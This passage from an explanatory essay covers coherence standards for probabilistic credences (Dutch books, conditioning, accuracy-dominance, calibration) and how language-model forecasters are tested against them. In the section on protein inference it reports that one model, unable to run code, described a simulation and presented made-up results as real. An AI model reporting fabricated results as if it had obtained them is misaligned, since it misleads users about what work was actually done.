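Chat models are trained further after learning to predict text, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The paper still found similar gaps in four small chat models when they were given the same claims as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. An opponent could guarantee an average profit between 0.02 and 0.15 per unit staked, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the profits were concentrated on facts it was unsure of. On bets involving negations and rewordings of a claim, the median profit was 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5, for claims about which of two mountains is higher, but zero for claims about capital cities. The paper warns that this pattern was noticed afterwards, so it doesn't test the theorem.

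The first run of these measurements had to be discarded because of an elicitation fault. One of the answer options was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", so the software read some answers the wrong way round. This error made the answers look wildly incoherent between formats.

### When should two contexts agree?

The perfect predictor can rationally give different probabilities in the two contexts, because in its training text, style is evidence about who is writing and so about what comes next. But asking casually whether the painting is genuine gives no evidence about the painting. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* therefore requires equal prices only across contexts that the people deploying a model have declared to have the same meaning. A price difference between those contexts is an error for the deployers' purposes, even if it is good text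 prediction.

A model's answers to the same question should differ between two contexts if one contains relevant information that the other lacks. Similarly, a forecaster who has read a relevant news headline should give a different probability from one who hasn't, and a Dutch book made from their two probabilities doesn't show that either is at fault.

Some cases are harder to classify. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, every question came with a remark about a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. A forecaster who hears that someone leans towards an event may reasonably raise her probability for it a little, and another who hears that someone leans towards its negation may do the same for the negation. Their probabilities will then add up to more than 1, though neither has made a mistake. But the person in the experiment admitted to knowing little about forecasting, so a large shift would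 be hard to defend.

The wording of a question can be evidence too. Someone who has no idea how much of the Donbass Russia holds might take a question about 75 per cent as a hint that the true figure is near that. This could explain part of Gemini's error, although a well-informed forecaster would learn little from the hint.

### Model, conversation or role?

A tester therefore has to decide whose credences to test. Treating the whole *model* as the believer suits the company with two swimming pools, which loses money when its managers' conversations are inconsistent with each other. But it also tests the model on what it writes as a character in a story, and on forecasts it made with different information. Treating each *conversation* as a believer avoids this, and it suits an AI agent that does all its work in one context. But a conversation containing one question about the weather can't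 fail, because any single credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits some probability distribution. Most of the failures found across separate chats would no longer count, though the company would still lose money.

Andrews suggests a unit between the two. For each batch of questions, the tester fixes a role, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and checks coherence within that role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The tester can still ask the questions in separate conversations. For a fair comparison, the tester should also give the model the same information each time, which fixing a role doesn't guarantee.

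Whoever runs the test has to choose the role beforehand, and on practical grounds. Otherwise, every change of wording could count as a new role, and no model would ever fail. The pool company might reasonably decide that "a forecaster advising this company on tomorrow's weather" is one role, however its managers phrase their questions. It would then count the answers of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain as a failure.

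Andrews and Sarkar's basic experiment comes close to meeting these conditions, since the role and the evidence were the same in every session. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were still slightly exploitable, and randomness explains little of that. The answers alone don't show whether the model has incoherent credences even within a single role, or has coherent ones that it distorts a little differently each time it states one to four decimal places.

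## Must credences also fit together as evidence arrives?

The probability axioms constrain a forecaster's credences at any one time, but not how she changes them as evidence arrives. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in rain, then reads a weather bulletin that predicts clear skies. She could reasonably lower her credence to 0.3, but the axioms would also let her raise it to 0.9, as long as she lowered her credence in no rain to 0.1.

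The usual rule for updating credences on new evidence is *conditioning*. A person's conditional credence in *A* given *E* is her credence that both are true, divided by her credence in *E*. If she learns *E* and nothing else, conditioning requires her new credence in *A* to equal her old conditional credence. The philosopher David Lewis proved that in certain natural situations, anyone who follows a different rule is open to a diachronic Dutch book, in which the opponent places some bets before that person learns something and some after. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Paul Teller made the proof widely known in 1973 and credited Lewis.

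### Three bets and a barometer

William Talbott gives a numerical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapted here to the weather. Suppose the forecaster has credence 0.2 that her barometer will fall tonight, and 0.1 that it will fall and rain will follow tomorrow. Her conditional credence in rain, given a fall, is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. But she plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 in rain if the barometer falls. An opponent who knows this offers her three bets:

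1. Before she looks at the barometer, he sells her a bet that pays 0.10 if it falls. At her credence of 0.2, this costs her 0.02.
2. At the same time, he buys from her, for 0.50, a bet that pays 1 if it rains. If the barometer doesn't fall, they cancel this bet and she returns the 0.50.
3. If the barometer falls, he sells her a bet that pays 1 if it rains, for 0.60.

If the barometer doesn't fall, she loses the 0.02 she paid for the first bet. If it falls, she gains 0.08 on the first bet but loses 0.10 by selling a bet on rain for 0.50 and buying the same bet for 0.60. She loses 0.02 overall, whether or not it rains.

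Her original credences determine the price of the second bet, because selling it is equivalent to selling two ordinary bets, one that pays 1 if the barometer falls and it rains, for 0.10, and one that pays 0.50 if the barometer doesn't fall, for 0.40. If she had planned to adopt a credence below 0.5, the opponent would have taken the opposite side of the second and third bets. If she had planned to condition, he could not have exploited her, because every bet would have had an expected gain of zero by her original credences.

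The opponent has to choose his side of the second bet before the barometer moves, so he needs to know her plan. If she might jump to either 0.4 or 0.6 on a whim, he can't be sure of winning. So the argument counts against planning to update in some other way, but not against a change of mind that nobody could have predicted.

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen used a similar Dutch book to defend a more demanding principle called *Reflection*. It says that a person's credence today that it will rain, on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be 0.9, should also be 0.9, and likewise for every other number. Reflection requires her to trust her future credence whatever the reason for the change.

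### Why must earlier and later selves agree?

In 1991, David Christensen pointed out that an opponent can also guarantee a loss for two people whose credences differ. Suppose Anna has credence 0.6 in rain and Ben has credence 0.4. The opponent sells Anna a bet that pays 1 if it rains, for 0.60, and buys the same bet from Ben for 0.40. Anna and Ben together lose 0.20 whether or not it rains, but nobody concludes that either of them is irrational. Christensen accepted the Dutch book argument for credences held at one time, but he saw no reason why a person's earlier and later credences must agree if two people's don't have to.

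If Anna and Ben were married and shared a bank account, they would have a good reason to talk before betting, but their opinions about the weather would be no less reasonable than before. So the fact that earlier and later selves share a bank account doesn't show that their credences must fit together.

Sometimes a person clearly shouldn't agree with her later self. Suppose a guest at a party has credence 0.3 that she could pass a driving test at midnight, and knows that by then drink will have raised it to 0.9. Reflection requires her to be 0.9 confident now. If she isn't, an opponent can buy a bet on her passing from her for 0.30 now and sell it back to her at midnight for 0.90. But she would do better to give a friend her car keys and wallet, so that she can't drive or bet, than to adopt the opinion she expects to have when drunk. Forgetting also allows such trades. Most people are sure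 what they had for breakfast today and expect to be much less sure in a year, so an opponent can sell them a bet on it now and buy it back later for less.

These cases refute Reflection as a general rule, but they don't count against Lewis's argument in the same way. The guest has one opinion about her driving, and she rejects the opinion she will have at midnight. The forecaster with the barometer doesn't expect to get drunk or forget anything. She is willing to sell a bet on rain for 0.50 if the barometer falls, but she also plans to treat 0.60 as the right price if it falls. She has two answers to the same question before any evidence arrives, much like the person in Armendt's account who puts two values on one option.

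So Reflection is reasonable only when a person expects to change her credences solely by conditioning on what she learns. In that case Reflection follows from conditioning, and a separate Dutch book argument for it adds little.

Lewis's argument fits a language model better than it fits most people. Developers fix the model's weights before the evidence arrives, so anyone with access can learn how it would respond to each possible piece of evidence by trying each in a separate conversation. Within one conversation, the earlier text normally stays in the model's context, so forgetting is harder to excuse.

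### The average of tomorrow's credences

A tester can check part of this without asking for conditional credences, by testing the *martingale condition*. This condition requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences one expects to have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely one thinks each possible piece of evidence is. Yamin and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they checked how models' probabilities of illness changed with one more fact.

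Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.2. If she conditions, it will become 0.5 if the barometer falls and 0.125 if it doesn't. Her credence that the barometer will fall is 0.2, so the average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2. If she instead moves to 0.6 when it falls, the average is 0.22. Before she has any evidence for rain, she then expects to become more confident of it.

She could pass this check without conditioning. If she moved to 0.6 after a fall and to 0.1 otherwise, the average would again be 0.2, but both updates would be wrong, and the three bets would still cost her 0.02.

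*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an opponent can extract when the condition fails. Let *D* be the gap between the present prediction and the expected average of later ones. For a yes-or-no claim, this is the difference between two credences. If the believer must always have enough money to cover the most she could owe on bets she has sold, the largest loss that an opponent can guarantee is *D*/(1 + *D*) of her initial wealth. For a gap of 0.1, that is about 9 per cent.

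To see where the formula comes from, suppose her credence in rain is 0.5 today, but she expects it to average 0.4 tomorrow. The opponent sells her a bet for 0.50 that pays 1 if it rains. He also pays her 0.40 for her promise to give him a sum equal to her new credence tomorrow. Tomorrow he buys the same bet from her at a price equal to that credence, and she uses the money to keep her promise. The two bets cancel, so she has lost 0.10. Larger stakes would increase her loss, but she must be able to cover them. If she starts with 1 and he multiplies all the stakes by *s*, she has 1 − 0.1*s* left after today's trades and might owe as much as *s* tomorrow. The largest *s* she can cover is 1/1.1, which gives a loss of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091.

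The same average shift in credence can be trivial in a model that reacts strongly to evidence and serious in one that hardly reacts. Reason and colleagues therefore define an *incoherence ratio*. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the square of the average shift divided by the variance of the later credences (their average squared distance from their mean). For the forecaster who moves to 0.6 or 0.125, the average shift is 0.02 and the variance is 0.0361, so the ratio is about 0.01. For someone whose credence rises by 0.1 whatever she learns, the variance is zero and the ratio is infinite.

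### A warning about decisions

Reason and colleagues tested statistical and machine-learning models that predict numbers or categories from data, but no language models. They fed each model new data drawn from its own predictions. Exact Bayesian methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero. Some methods with a Bayesian design did no better than methods without one. BART, which averages many decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71 on the numerical datasets, compared with 0.47 for a simple method that copies the nearest known cases and 0.90 for CatBoost, a popular tree-based program.

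The most accurate model was often not the most coherent. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate model on seven of eight datasets. But on all five datasets where the task was to predict a category, its ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate.

Incoherence can affect decisions that depend on what a model expects to learn, such as which measurement a researcher should make next. Several standard formulas estimate how informative each measurement would be, and for a coherent model they all agree. For the eight approximate models that Reason and colleagues tested on this task, two of the formulas led to different choices of data in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. In a simpler experiment, one model chose worse data than random selection when it used one of these formulas,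 and nearly matched exact Bayesian updating when it used the other.

Models with higher ratios had more distorted estimates, but the ratio didn't predict the loss from a changed decision, which depended on the model's accuracy. Two models with about the same ratio had their choices changed in 80 and 26 per cent of decisions, and the loss per change was almost nine times as large for the first. Reason and colleagues therefore call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", and a model that conditions perfectly on false assumptions would give no such warning.

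### Evidence that a model invents

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had already applied the martingale condition to older language models. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 flips of a biased coin and let it continue the sequence. The flips it made up contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions.

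When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian method, with GPT-4 the main exception. They strayed more often when they generated 100. Falck and colleagues note that a small chance of error at each step builds up over a long sequence, so the longer test is weaker evidence about how a model handles a single new fact. But in an experiment with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on a fairly short continuation.

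*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) looks for the same fault in answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. A model answers one question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The probabilities it gives the options drift in the early rounds. Sampling noise can't fully explain this drift, because the paper calculates the exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

Other tests use a model's reasoning or real evidence. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a language model reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of scientific papers, and had a second model judge how confident the first model's output seemed before and after the reasoning. The judged confidence tended to move further in the direction the first model already leaned. They call this belief entrenchment, and found that it was associated with worse Brier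 scores on questions with known answers.

But a predictable change across many questions doesn't have to mean incoherent updating. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to claims of which 90 per cent come true and 0.3 to claims of which 10 per cent come true. She then learns the outcomes and conditions on them perfectly. Her credences in the first group rise by 0.2 on average and those in the second fall by 0.2, so she looks entrenched when she was only underconfident. This may partly explain why the score correlated with accuracy. Reason and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the evidence from the model's own predictions.

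### Reasoning, code and the right inputs

Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models could update their credences by conditioning when they had all the necessary numbers in context. They invented proteins and told each model how likely every protein was to produce each measurement. In one example, four proteins were equally likely at the start. The first measurement was about 29 times as likely for one protein as for another, and it practically ruled out the remaining two. The correct credences in the two leading proteins were then 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately, but exactly the right numbers when it could reason first.

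The full experiment had eight proteins and let the models choose which measurements to make. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. Reasoning brought newer models close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or calculations that the model ran out of room to finish.

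Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They calculated the correct credences from the model's own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal. This test is closer to Lewis's requirement because it compares a model's later credences with what its other judgements imply. Gemma 4 31B's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it was allowed to reason.

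Some versions of the protein problem have no exact formula and need a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these credences after two measurements, depending on the tools and instructions it had:

| Protein | Correct, by simulation | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
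| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

When limited to reasoning, Gemini correctly recognized that it needed a simulation, described one it had no way to run, and reported made-up results. When told not to simulate, it made rough approximations and wrongly gave two proteins a credence of zero. Those zeros would be especially harmful later, since conditioning can never raise a credence of zero. When given code, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. Gemini's credences add up to 1 in all three cases, so an opponent limited to bets on these four proteins, all placed at one time, could not exploit them, even when the results were made up.

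These experiments show that some models can do the calculation, but outside an invented world nobody gives them the correct probabilities to put into it. Making models larger may not solve this problem. *BayesBench* (Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at accumulating evidence about a hidden cause, but didn't reliably make better predictions from it. Models may also give their prior knowledge too little weight. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models changed their beliefs most after the first result, which suggests that the data had largely replaced their prior beliefs.

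In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), Chen, Jörke and colleagues studied models that had to supply the probabilities themselves. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, it takes a model's initial credences in four hypotheses and its estimates of how likely the evidence is under each, and combines them by Bayes' rule. Chen and colleagues call the distance between the result and the model's actual update the *information processing gap*. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led the model to use what looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world.

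For example, suppose a patient is equally likely to have flu or a cold, and has a symptom that is twice as common with flu. The right credence in flu is about 0.67. A model that wrongly estimates the symptom to be ten times as common with flu will reach 0.91 if it conditions on the symptom. If it answers 0.7 instead, an opponent who knew all its numbers in advance could make a diachronic Dutch book against it, but 0.7 is much closer to the right credence.

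## Is accuracy or calibration a better standard?

In the flu example, the answer of 0.7 breaks the rule of conditioning but is much closer to the right credence than the 0.91 the rule produces. This seems to favor judging credences by how close they come to the truth rather than by whether a bookmaker could exploit them.

The philosopher James Joyce thought the case for coherence should start with accuracy. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, separates prudential reasons for a belief, which concern the believer's happiness, from epistemic reasons, which concern how accurately the belief represents the world. A sure loss is a prudential matter, and Joyce quotes Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara's complaint that it "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs". He set out to show that incoherent credences also have a fault that would bother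 someone who cared only about accuracy.

### More error, whatever the weather

We can measure the inaccuracy of the believer with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain by adding the squared gaps between her credences and the truth. We can then compare her inaccuracy with that of someone who has credence 0.5 in each.

| | Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 | Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
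| It stays dry | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

She would have been more accurate with 0.5 and 0.5 in either case, and she could have known this without looking at the sky. Her credences are *accuracy-dominated*, meaning that some other credences score better in every possible outcome. Credences that sum to less than 1 are dominated too. In Joyce's example, someone has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, which gives a Brier score of 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. With 0.7 and 0.3, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.49.

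No rival set of credences is more accurate than a coherent set in every outcome. Suppose a believer has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. By her own credences, the expected squared error of her 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Moving to 0.65 would raise it to 0.2425, and every other number also does worse than 0.6. A rival set that was more accurate in every outcome would have a lower expected error by her credences, and no set does. The converse of the Dutch book theorem has nearly the same proof.

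Statisticians call a score *proper* if a person with credence *p* in a claim always expects to do best by stating *p*. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) proved that, under any continuous proper score, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every outcome, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

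### The same verdict for different reasons

So the betting test and the accuracy test rule out exactly the same credences. *Scoring Rules and Coherence* (2008) recounts that de Finetti defined coherence both as freedom from sure loss and as freedom from domination under squared error, and showed that the two definitions agree. His geometrical picture explains why. The believer's two credences each differ by 0.1 from those in the nearest coherent pair. These differences give the stakes of the Dutch book, and their squares add up to 0.02, the drop in total error from 0.52 to 0.50.

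The accuracy argument doesn't depend on the premises that caused problems for the betting argument. It involves no buying or selling, so it doesn't matter whether a credence fixes a price, whether a man needs his bus fare, or whether bookmakers exist. The argument also applies to Christensen's beings without preferences, and to a language model that places no bets on its answers.

*Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) credits Nielsen and Alexander Pruss with proofs that require the score to be continuous but don't assume that the total error is a sum of errors on separate claims. That assumption might seem to bring back the package principle.

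The argument does need an aim. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value (1 or 0) and holds that a rational believer must try to make such estimates accurate. This is a substantial claim about rationality when applied to a person, but it is easier to accept for a forecasting model, because users want accuracy from the model whether or not the model itself aims at it.

The guarantee is also narrow, since only coherent pairs with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 are certain to beat 0.6 and 0.6. If the believer has good evidence for rain, she would probably do better to keep her 0.6 and lower the other credence to 0.4. Her total error would then be 0.32 if it rained and 0.72 if it didn't. If the chance of rain is 0.6, that averages 0.48, which is better than the 0.50 she would get from credences of 0.5 and 0.5, but it isn't a sure improvement on 0.6 and 0.6.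 Konek's coin example illustrates the same point for bets.

### Who chooses the score?

The result depends heavily on how one measures error. Suppose we add up the plain gaps between credences and truth instead of the squared gaps. The believer with 0.6 and 0.6 then has a total error of 1 whatever the weather, and so does the believer with 0.5 and 0.5. In a three-horse race with exactly one winner, credences of 1/3 in each horse give a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.33, whichever horse wins. Credences of 0 in each horse give a total error of 1, so these incoherent credences dominate the coherent ones.

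Defenders reply that the plain gap isn't a proper score. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain expects an error of 0.48 if she states 0.6, 0.47 if she states 0.65, and the least error if she claims to be certain of rain. But a critic can ask why that disqualifies the measure. If we reject it because it would tempt *coherent* people to abandon their credences, we protect their credences in a way we never protected anyone else's. Pruss, building on an observation by John Norton, argues that requiring a proper score unfairly favors coherent credences, and concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for the probability axioms, but not much.

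Joyce recognised this danger. He criticised an earlier argument by Roger Rosenkrantz for assuming that everyone should minimise expected inaccuracy, because a person with incoherent credences has no single expected inaccuracy to minimise. Suppose she has credence 1/3 in each of three exclusive claims, one of which must be true, but 3/4 in "the second or the third". By Rosenkrantz's principles, her best credence in the first claim is 1/3 if she considers the three claims separately, but about 0.31 if she treats the last two as one claim.

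Joyce therefore began with six conditions he thought any measure of inaccuracy should meet. Under one of them, weak convexity, if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either. Otherwise, he argued, a person could raise her credences and become less accurate, then raise them again by the same amounts and regain her original accuracy. The plain gap between credence and truth fails this condition. On a rainy day, credences of 1 in both rain and no rain have a total error of 1, and so do credences of 0 in both and credences of 0.5 in both. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that two of the six conditions are implausible and that Joyce's argument fails without them.

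For language models there is a more practical reason to prefer proper scores. If a developer trained a forecaster to minimise the absolute difference between its forecast and the outcome, it would learn to forecast 1 whenever its credence in rain was above 0.5, and users couldn't tell a 0.6 chance of rain from a 0.95 chance. This is a good reason to use a proper score for anyone who wants informative forecasts, but it doesn't show that incoherent credences are irrational.

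### Coherent and wrong, calibrated and useless

An incoherent forecaster is less accurate than she could have been, but she may still be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose it rains in a town on nine days in ten. One forecaster says 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain every day. These credences are coherent, but their average Brier score is 0.73 (lower is better). Another says 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, and her average score is 0.095. She could have improved it to 0.0925 with the coherent credences 0.85 and 0.15. Although an opponent can make a Dutch book against her and not against the first forecaster, her forecasts are more useful to someone planning a picnic.

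A calibration test detects the coherent forecaster's mistake, since the claims she gives 10 per cent come true 90 per cent of the time. But calibration tests can miss other failings, which Joyce illustrates with four claims, the first two true and the last two false.

| | Ann | Bea | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Claim 2 (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Claim 3 (false) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
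| Claim 4 (false) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Squared calibration error | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims she gives 0.5 are true. Bea is less well calibrated, although each of her credences is closer to the truth than Ann's. Suppose Cal has strong evidence for the first two claims and learns that exactly two of the four are true. He should stay confident of the first two and lower his credences in the others. But if he only wanted good calibration, he could guarantee a perfect score by ignoring his evidence and lowering his first two credences to 0.5. Joyce acknowledges a debt here to Seidenfeld's *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*.

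The last two rows of the table are related. If a fraction *f* of the claims to which someone gives credence *p* are true, her average squared error on those claims is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The first term is her calibration error. The second is zero if the claims are all true or all false, and largest if half are true. Ann's Brier score is 0 + 0.25, and Bea's is 0.0025 + 0. So the Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster separates true claims from false ones.

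A language model that gets 70 per cent of trivia questions right, and says it is 70 per cent sure every time, is perfectly calibrated but gives its users no idea which answers to check. Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of zero in Matta and colleagues' test, and this was no more helpful. Calibration doesn't ensure coherence either, as Kato's example of the two weather questions showed.

Accuracy is therefore the better standard of the two, but it is slow and expensive to apply. Testers have to wait for outcomes, and even then much of the score depends on how predictable the questions were. If coherence were correlated with accuracy, testers could check coherence today instead of waiting.

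### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues designed their consistency tests partly to find out. Their "arbitrage" metric resembles the accuracy argument, because a trader who moves a price earns the difference between the logarithmic scores of the new price and the old one. The trader's largest guaranteed profit is therefore the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy, measured by that score, that other answers could offer. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. The trader does best by moving both prices to 0.5. If it rains, the trader loses 0.182 on the price of rain and gains 0.223 on the price of no rain, for a profit of 0.041. The profit is the same if it stays dry.

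They compared these profits with Brier scores for about a dozen forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The questions all had known answers and came from forecasting websites and news articles. They left out any forecaster that did worse than answering 50 per cent every time, because including it would have made the correlations look stronger. In the table below, a positive correlation means that forecasters with fewer or smaller violations were more accurate.

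| What was compared with the Brier score | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "*A* and *B*" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "*A* or *B*" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check multiplies the chance of *A* by the chance of *B* given *A* and compares the product with the chance of both. This check and a three-event version tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check, which most resembles the rain example, hardly tracked accuracy at all on the news questions.

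The last row suggests that general ability could explain much of this. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, including probability and forecasting, and errors on an exam unrelated to future events predicted Brier scores nearly as well as the ten checks did together. An alternative metric, which counts how many standard deviations a violation is from what random sampling would produce, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. Still, with so few forecasters, many of them versions of the same model, even a correlation of 0.49 could be chance. General ability could also explain Andrews and Sarkar's rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy on stock returns.

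There is also evidence against a general link between consistency and accuracy. Raj and others (2023), cited by Paleka and colleagues, compared models' consistency across rewordings with their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They found little or no correlation. This isn't surprising, since a model that has learned a popular myth can repeat it however the question is worded.

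### An invasion of Austria

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, published in 2026, reports a stronger connection. FutureSearch, which runs a benchmark for AI forecasting, had nine agents research and answer the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. A reviewing model then looked for answers from the same agent that didn't fit together and revised them. FutureSearch measured inconsistency as the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer moved each forecast.

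The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, at 0.96 points per question, and had the best Brier score, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, at 2.04 points, and had the worst. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences in revision size were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for differences in Brier score.

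However, this measure has little to do with coherence as de Finetti defined it. In FutureSearch's own illustration, an agent gives an 8 per cent chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7 per cent chance that it will invade Austria. No opponent can exploit these answers, because Austria is one of those countries and 7 is less than 8. But they imply an 87.5 per cent chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia does invade another European country, which is absurd. A sensible reviewer would raise the 8 a little and cut the 7 a lot.

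To do that, the reviewer has to know something about Russia and Austria. Logic alone would equally allow 7 per cent for Estonia. The number of points moved may therefore mainly measure how far an agent's opinions are from the reviewer's. If the reviewer is a decent forecaster, agents that disagree with it more will tend to be less accurate, even if each agent's answers fit together.

Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 30 per cent chance and another gives it 80 per cent, and each gives no rain the remainder. Both are coherent. A reviewer who has seen the radar and thinks 30 per cent is about right will leave the first forecast alone and revise the second heavily. The size of her revisions will predict accuracy very well, but it will reflect what she knows about the weather, not how coherent the forecasts are.

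FutureSearch's other results are compatible with both readings. The revisions improved all nine agents' Brier scores, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, although only four of the improvements were statistically clear. The agents that needed more revision generally gained more. FutureSearch takes this to mean that inconsistent agents have more for a reviewer to fix, but the same pattern would appear if the reviewer pulled every agent towards its own, slightly better, estimates. The small gains might suggest that the reviewer's estimates weren't much better than the agents', though revisions of one or two points could hardly have produced large gains.

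One way to test this would be to show the reviewer each forecast without any related questions. If its revisions still tracked accuracy, its knowledge would explain the result. Another useful check would be whether the reviewer had learned any of the outcomes in training. FutureSearch checked this for Opus 5 as a forecaster, because its training data ran closest to the dates of the questions, and found no contamination.

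FutureSearch argues that forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if they describe a coherent world that isn't ours, and that producing such a set "takes effort". That seems too optimistic, because a single false assumption can produce one. A forecaster who wrongly expects a recession will make errors about unemployment, interest rates and the next election that are all consistent with each other. Language models learn from much the same text, so a model reviewing the forecasts may well share the assumption and see nothing to correct. This is especially worrying for forecasts decades ahead, where FutureSearch thinks consistency is the best signal available and nobody can yet check it against outcomes.

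The article also makes a small mistake about coherence when it says that an agent answering 50 per cent to everything would be "perfectly consistent and useless". The agent would be useless, but its answers would not always be consistent. If three candidates are standing and exactly one will win, its answers add up to 150 per cent, and an opponent can guarantee a profit of 0.17 per unit staked. The answers are also accuracy-dominated, because their total squared error is 0.75 whoever wins, while answers of 1/3 would give 0.67.

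Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50 per cent every time passes only some checks, including those for negation and rewording. It fails the conditional check because the answers for *A* and for *B* given *A* multiply to 0.25, but the answer for "*A* and *B*" is 0.5.

### What repair guarantees

The theorem about accuracy guarantees that if someone replaces a set of incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent set, their total squared error will fall by at least the square of the distance between the two sets, whatever happens.

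Kotawala applied this to systems that combine answers from several models. An average of coherent forecasts is always coherent, so a system that averaged the models' answers would be coherent if each model were coherent about the whole group of questions. But it takes less computation to ask one model about each question and put the answers side by side, and those answers can be incoherent together. For the four specialists on AI start-ups, whose answers added up to 2.50, the repair subtracts a quarter of the excess over 1, or 0.375, from each answer.

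Simpler remedies were less reliable. Giving the models web search results made the answers no better or worse in 20 of 30 cases. Asking another model to combine the answers cut the average distance from coherence from 0.214 to 0.028, but it moved seven of 100 sets further away. When Kotawala showed each specialist the alternatives and the other specialists' earlier answers, the average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but all 20 sets were still incoherent. Subtracting the excess takes about a millisecond and always works if someone has told the system which answers should add up.

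In Kotawala's betting experiment, repair increased the money on the winning outcome by about 12 per cent on a typical bet. But the least incoherent half of the bets showed no measurable gain, while the increase was about 25 per cent in the most incoherent quarter.

The repaired forecasts also had better Brier scores, including those from the panel of stronger models, whose score improved by 0.012. That improvement was highly significant, but it isn't evidence about the models. When exactly one outcome in a group happens, the repair always reduces the squared error, even for random forecasts, so only the size of the gain is an empirical finding. Kotawala makes a similar point and treats the betting results as the more informative test because they don't follow from the geometry alone.

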